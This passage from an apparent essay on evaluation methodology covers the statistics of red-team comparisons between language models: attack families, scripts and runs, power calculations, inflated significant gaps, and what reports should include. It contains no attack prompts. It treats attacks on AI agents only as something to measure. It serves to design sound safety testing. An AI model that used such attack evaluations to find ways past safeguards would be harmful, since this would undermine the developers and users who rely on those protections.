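Five times as many runs on the original 20 families barely reduces the standard error, however the evaluator divides the runs. With 20 families, it can't fall below √0.006, or 7.7 points. Using the same number of runs on 100 families halves the standard error.

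Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on school mathematics problems that software generates from templates. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems. The standard deviation of one model's score across draws was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, 3.9 with 50, 6.6 with 20 and 9.2 with ten. Ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the templates, contained the true score in 99% of draws from 100 templates but only 51% of draws from ten. These figures are for a single model's score, whereas the loss in a paired comparison depends on how much the gap between the two models varies from template to template.

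As before, the family term drops out if the claim covers only the tested families. If the claim covers only the tested scripts, as when a developer checks whether an update fixed the model's vulnerability to them, only the run term remains, and all three designs have a standard error of 1.4 points.

### When more runs or more variants pay

New families cost more than runs, because someone has to think of them. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the number of runs per problem that gives the most precision for the money. The same reasoning extends to families. Write *c*(F) for the cost of a new idea, *c*(S) for the cost of one more script and *c*(R) for the cost of running it once against both models. The best design has

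R = √[(run variance/script variance) × *c*(S)/*c*(R)],
S = √[(script variance/family variance) × *c*(F)/*c*(S)].

With the variances above, five scripts per family is the best number only if a new family costs 60 times as much as another script in the same family. If it costs ten times as much, two scripts per family are enough. Four runs per script make sense if a script costs as much as eight runs.

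Running attacks can cost far more than generating them. In *SIR* (2026), a study of automated attacks on AI agents that operate a computer, running 50 cases cost about $250 on Claude Opus 4.8 and $25 on Gemini 3.5, while generating the attacks cost $1. At those prices, one run per script is enough. But cheaply generated scripts may all be variants of a few ideas, and would then add little to F.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how much repetition helps by running 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, with two versions of the prompt. About 80% of the problems had the same outcome on all five runs, so even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14%. The models ran at a fairly low temperature, and repetition would help more if their output were more random. Miller gives a hypothetical case in which the variance between runs is three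 times the variance between questions. With 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest gap that the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Evaluators who don't know which case they are in can run a subset of the scripts two or three times. Zhou and colleagues found that this gives a usable estimate of the run variance, which a single run can't provide.

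Testing alternative wordings of a prompt uses calls that could go to other questions or to repeats. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divides a fixed number of calls on a general-knowledge test among questions, wordings and repeats. Questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the paper recommends using all the available questions before adding new wordings.

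### How many families a 12-point gap needs

The power of a test is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. According to *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014), this requires a true difference of 2.8 standard errors. An estimate must reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that for 80% of estimates to be significant.

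If the gap has a standard deviation of τ across families, its standard error is τ/√F. Setting the gap δ equal to 2.8 standard errors gives

F = (2.8 × τ/δ)².

In the example, τ is 39.1 points for families of five scripts, so detecting a gap of 12 points requires (2.8 × 39.1/12)², or about 84 families (420 scripts). If the evaluator treated scripts as independent, the calculation would give only about 100 scripts, and the evaluator would conclude that the existing benchmark was large enough. That benchmark's actual power to detect a 12-point gap is a little over 25%, and it reaches 80% power only for gaps of about 25 points.

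Larger families would hardly reduce the number of families needed, since even unlimited scripts per family would leave it at 79. Smaller families are far more efficient. With one script per family, the benchmark would need 106 families, and therefore 106 scripts in total instead of 420.

The claim being tested affects the required sample size even more than the design does. Detecting a difference of 6 points instead of 12 takes four times as many families. Testing all 28 pairs among eight models with a Bonferroni correction roughly doubles the number of families, to about 168. The required sample size grows much faster when attacks rarely work. Kaur calculates that distinguishing a 1% success rate from a 0.5% rate takes 4,670 independent prompts per model. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, has about 23% power for that comparison, even with a more lenient one-sided test.

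The figure of 84 is uncertain because it relies on a standard deviation from only 20 families, 15 of which showed no gap. Even if the gaps followed a normal distribution, which they don't, a 95% interval for the number needed would run from about 50 to 180. In Qiu's experiments, larger pilots gave more accurate predictions. When a pilot used templates from six source questions, the predicted increase in the standard deviation was between 38% too low and 20% too high in nine out of ten splits. With 15 or more source questions, the prediction was between 12% too low and 16% too high.

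Earlier results can serve as the pilot without extra testing. On a set of coding tasks from 12 software projects, Qiu predicted the spread of a typical new system's score almost as well from three earlier systems as from ten. Individual systems differed, though, and the gap between two closely related models may be unusually stable.

Simulation is an alternative when the formula's assumptions are doubtful. The evaluator simulates many data sets with a known gap, analyses each one as planned and estimates power as the share of significant results. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) did this before its study, with 1,000 simulations for each design. The researchers also set the effect to zero and confirmed that false positives stayed near 5%. They later had to exclude 24% of attack sequences, more than they had expected,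 so a plan needs some extra sequences. Their regression allowed for overall differences between statements but not for differences in how statements responded to the type of attack. If those responses also varied, the true power was lower than the simulations suggested.

### Why significant results from small tests exaggerate

With 20 families and a standard error of 8.8 points, an estimated gap has to reach about 17 points to be significant, or 18 with the *t* distribution. If the true gap is 12, every significant result in the right direction overstates it. The table uses the normal approximation to show what would happen over many such benchmarks.

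| True gap (points) | Power | Average size of a significant estimate | Significant results that favour the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% | 21 | 6% |
| 12 | 28% | 23 | 0.2% |
| 25 | 82% | 28 | Almost none |

The average significant estimate is over 20 points whether the true gap is 5 or 12 points, because the significance threshold largely determines its size. Estimates are correct on average across all results, but too large on average when people publish or notice only the significant gaps. Picking the largest of 28 gaps on a leaderboard has a similar effect.

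Medicine has the same difficulty. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, estimated the power of 23,747 clinical trials to detect the true effects of their treatments. The median was 13%, and a significant result at that power overstates the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average. They propose shrinking each estimate towards zero by an amount learned from all the trials. To do the same, red-team evaluators would first need a similar collection of past comparisons, including those with unremarkable results.

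The assumed gap for a new benchmark should therefore come from outside evidence, as Gelman and Carlin recommend, and not from the gap that an old benchmark happened to find. For A and B, 12 points is a sensible target if a gap of that size would change someone's decision, but not merely because the first test produced it. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that exaggeration ratios are of limited use in design and that it is better to report, among other things, the critical effect size, which is the smallest estimate that would be significant. Here that is 18 points, and it is easy to include in a report.

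### What to report

Kaur proposes a template of 22 fields for tests in which no attack succeeded. A comparison of two models needs fewer:

- the claim, and the population of attacks it covers
- where the scripts came from, including any that someone dropped and why. Beyer and colleagues found safety studies that used as few as 40 prompts from larger sets, often with little explanation of the choice.
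- the numbers of families, scripts and runs, and the rule for grouping scripts into families
- the model versions and settings, the counting rule, and the judge's error rates for each model
- successes and attempts for each model in each family
- the paired gap, its interval, the unit of analysis and the number of comparisons
- the variance between families, so that others can plan their own tests
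- the smallest gap that the test had 80% power to detect
- refusal rates on harmless requests

Chandrahas's software prints a gap, an interval, a p-value and the number of items in one line. That is a good habit, but for attack scripts the line should also give the number of families. A fuller report of the example might read:

> We replayed 100 scripts from 20 attack families, five per family, once against each of models A and B. Two people judged every response without knowing which model wrote it. Attacks succeeded 30 times against A and 18 times against B, a gap of 12 percentage points. The 95% interval for the gap, calculated with families as the unit, runs from −6 to 30 points. Four families worked more often against A, one more often against B, and 15 showed no difference (sign test, p = 0.375). A did worse on these scripts, but we can't tell from these results which model is more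 vulnerable to new families of this kind. The test had 80% power only for gaps of about 25 points or more. We did not test attacks that adapt to each model.

The table of results by family would follow, along with the settings and refusal rates.

### Two papers and two system cards

*Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) compares two designs for a healthcare assistant and comes fairly close to this standard. The researchers replayed the same 20 scenarios on five models and pooled the results into 100 trials for each type of attack and design. If those trials were independent, an attack success rate of 20% would have a 95% interval of 13% to 29%. With only 20 independent trials, the interval would be 8% to 42%, which is what the paper gives for a single model. The researchers acknowledge that the pooled trials are not independent and add a sign test that compares the two designs by scenario, which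 is the right unit if each scenario is a separate idea.

*PACE* (2026), which presents a defence for AI agents that use tools, resamples whole tasks when several attacks share one. Its main tables give success rates without intervals, but it does not claim statistical significance from those rates. It also does not pool attack success across benchmarks that define success differently.

Comparisons in system cards tend to have looser wording. In its card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI reports that the "thinking" version did better than its predecessor on a set of jailbreaks and that the "instant" version did worse, partly because of grading errors. OpenAI also discloses that it removed the examples that all its models consistently withstood, which is useful to know because removing them widens every gap in percentage points.

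Anthropic's June 2026 card describes Claude Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to two earlier models in its vulnerability to attacks on agents. For any claim of equivalence, readers need to see an interval for the difference between the models and the margin that interval had to fall within.

Readers can rarely check such statements. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the disclosures reported how strongly the outcomes of related prompts were correlated.
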